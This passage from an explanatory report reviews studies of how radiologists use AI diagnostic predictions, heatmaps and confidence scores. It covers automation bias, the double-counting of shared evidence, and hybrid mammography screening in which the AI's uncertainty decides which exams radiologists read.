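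The radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases on their own and 66.2% after seeing the network's answer, while the network alone was right in 69.3%. They disagreed with it on an average of 22.6 cases and changed their minds on only 4.6 of them. These figures imply that the network was right in about 13.6 of the disagreements and the radiologist in nine. A radiologist who always switched would have matched the network's 69%, and one who knew exactly when to switch would have reached 81%. A perfect confidence score could therefore have raised accuracy from 66% to at most 81%.

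At least a month later, after studying figures on their own accuracy and the network's, the radiologists read 100 cases with the network's answer visible from the start. On the 50 cases that appeared in both sessions, their accuracy was 64.7%, no better than the 65.7% they had reached with the network's help in the earlier session. Readers who know that the AI is more accurate overall still don't know which of its answers to accept.

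The neurosurgeons who graded gliomas for Jin and Fatehi made better use of the AI. They had to tell glioblastoma from lower-grade glioma on 25 MRI scans, and 29 of the 35 finished. The AI was right on 88% of the scans. For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced it.

| | Accuracy | Answers changed from the previous step | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
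|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% | | | |
| With the AI's answer | 87.7% | 44 of 759 | 36 | 8 |
| With the AI's answer and heatmap | 88.5% | 13 of 759 | 9 | 4 |

The neurosurgeons initially disagreed with the AI on 144 answers and switched in 31% of these cases, compared with 20% in the prostate study. The small gain from the heatmap could be due to chance. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the AI's answer, but not how likely that answer is to be right, and some participants asked for the model's confidence.

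Other readers trust an AI too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

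Reliance can also change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and rejection rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

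### What radiologists did with the AI's probabilities

Of these experiments, the one on chest X-rays tests a displayed confidence score most directly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed 324 patients. The researchers released the data as Collab-CXR. The AI gave a probability for each of a range of findings. The radiologists gave their own probabilities with and without seeing the AI's, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most saw each patient only once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

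The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but not significantly closer to the specialists' diagnosis. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average distance from that diagnosis by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when its probability was in the middle range. The AI also improved readings where radiologists had been unsure without it, and worsened readings where they had been highly confident that the finding was absent.

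An uncertain prediction should leave a reader's opinion roughly where it was, so it is odd that it did harm. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes, which they estimated with the formula

final odds = (AI's evidence)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88.

If both exponents were 1, the reader would give the AI's evidence full weight. The exponent of 0.26 means that the radiologists gave it much less weight than their own opinion. They also made the mistake of treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

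Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, a radiologist puts this patient's probability at 0.10, and the AI puts it at 0.40. Taken alone, the AI's prediction raises the odds sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3. But if the AI has reacted to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered and dismissed, it adds nothing and the probability should stay at 0.10. The formula gives 0.19 because it counts the shadow twice. Double counting can leave the reader worse off than without the AI, whereas underweighting the AI's evidence would only reduce its benefit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that when readers who double-count have some of the same evidence as the AI, a weak AI harms them and only a sufficiently strong one helps. A clinician and a segmentation network also look at the same scan, so the same mistake could occur with tumour outlines.

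In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) sorted readings from 140 of these radiologists by the size of the AI's error. The table gives errors in points on a probability scale from 0 to 100.

| AI's error | Change in the radiologists' error with the AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 lower |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 higher |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 higher |
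| 60 to 80 | 6.6 higher |
| Over 80 | 16.8 higher |

Errors over 80 points are confident mistakes, such as a probability of 0.95 for a finding that is almost certainly absent. They were rare (371 readings, against 176,130 in the top row) but did the most damage per case. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict which radiologists benefited.

Another analysis of the data, Patel's *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, found that the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 15.7 times as high when the AI's confidence was above the median as when it was below. If the confidence is the AI's probability of disease, much of this difference probably reflects the AI and the radiologists recognising the same sick patients. Showing the AI's prediction had a much smaller effect, multiplying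 the odds by 1.66 when confidence was high and by 0.92 when it was low.

The reader's own calibration may matter too. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, measured yes-or-no accuracy over 15 findings for all 227 radiologists and found 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence in their own readings better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as much as the average gain. This is only an association, and it was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration with the ECE.

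### Finding the right answer

Doubting the AI helps only if the reader can then make a better judgement. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows how much this can depend on experience. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Where the AI had marked harmless vessels, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without the marks but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way.

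Even experience may not be enough to judge outlines, because the specialists in the study by Hoebel and colleagues disagreed most where the network was most uncertain.

### Letting the score decide who reads

Software can also apply a fixed rule to the score to decide which cases a radiologist reads, so nobody has to interpret the score. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of this by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. They used 41,469 archived screening mammograms from 15,522 women in Utrecht, chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested the method on the other half.

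For each exam, the AI gave a probability of cancer and an uncertainty, calculated as the entropy of its average probability for the most suspicious area. If the AI was certain, whether the woman should return for more tests depended only on its probability of cancer. If not, two radiologists read the exam, as is standard in Dutch screening.

| | Two radiologists read every exam | AI decides the exams it is certain about |
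|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI distinguished cancer more accurately on the exams it was certain about, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 on the others. Only one cancer that the radiologists had found would have been missed. The AI and the first radiologist were both certain that the exam was normal, but the second radiologist suspected cancer.

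The test replayed old decisions, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they read only the uncertain exams. They might concentrate better, or tire sooner because every case is difficult. The thresholds came from the same screening unit as the test exams. A new scanner can make a score miss far more failures without adding much to the workload. The AI alone would make 19% of the decisions to recall a woman, although most women prefer that at least one radiologist reads their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls.

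Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar result for chest X-rays by calculating the lowest-cost way to divide the cases. When seeing a confident prediction helped radiologists, the AI alone was still more accurate than they were with its help. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did better without seeing its prediction. The best plan therefore gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. For one common finding, the version of the plan that minimised errors also saved about half of the radiologists' time.

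The same plan for brain tumours would have staff outline the uncertain scans without seeing the AI's outline, losing the time that automatic outlining saves. The confident outlines would be used unchecked, and their errors would be hard to discover later. Many cancers missed in screening are eventually discovered because the women develop symptoms before their next exam, and the Dutch data included 34 such cases. But when a treated brain tumour grows back, a faulty outline is only one of several possible causes.
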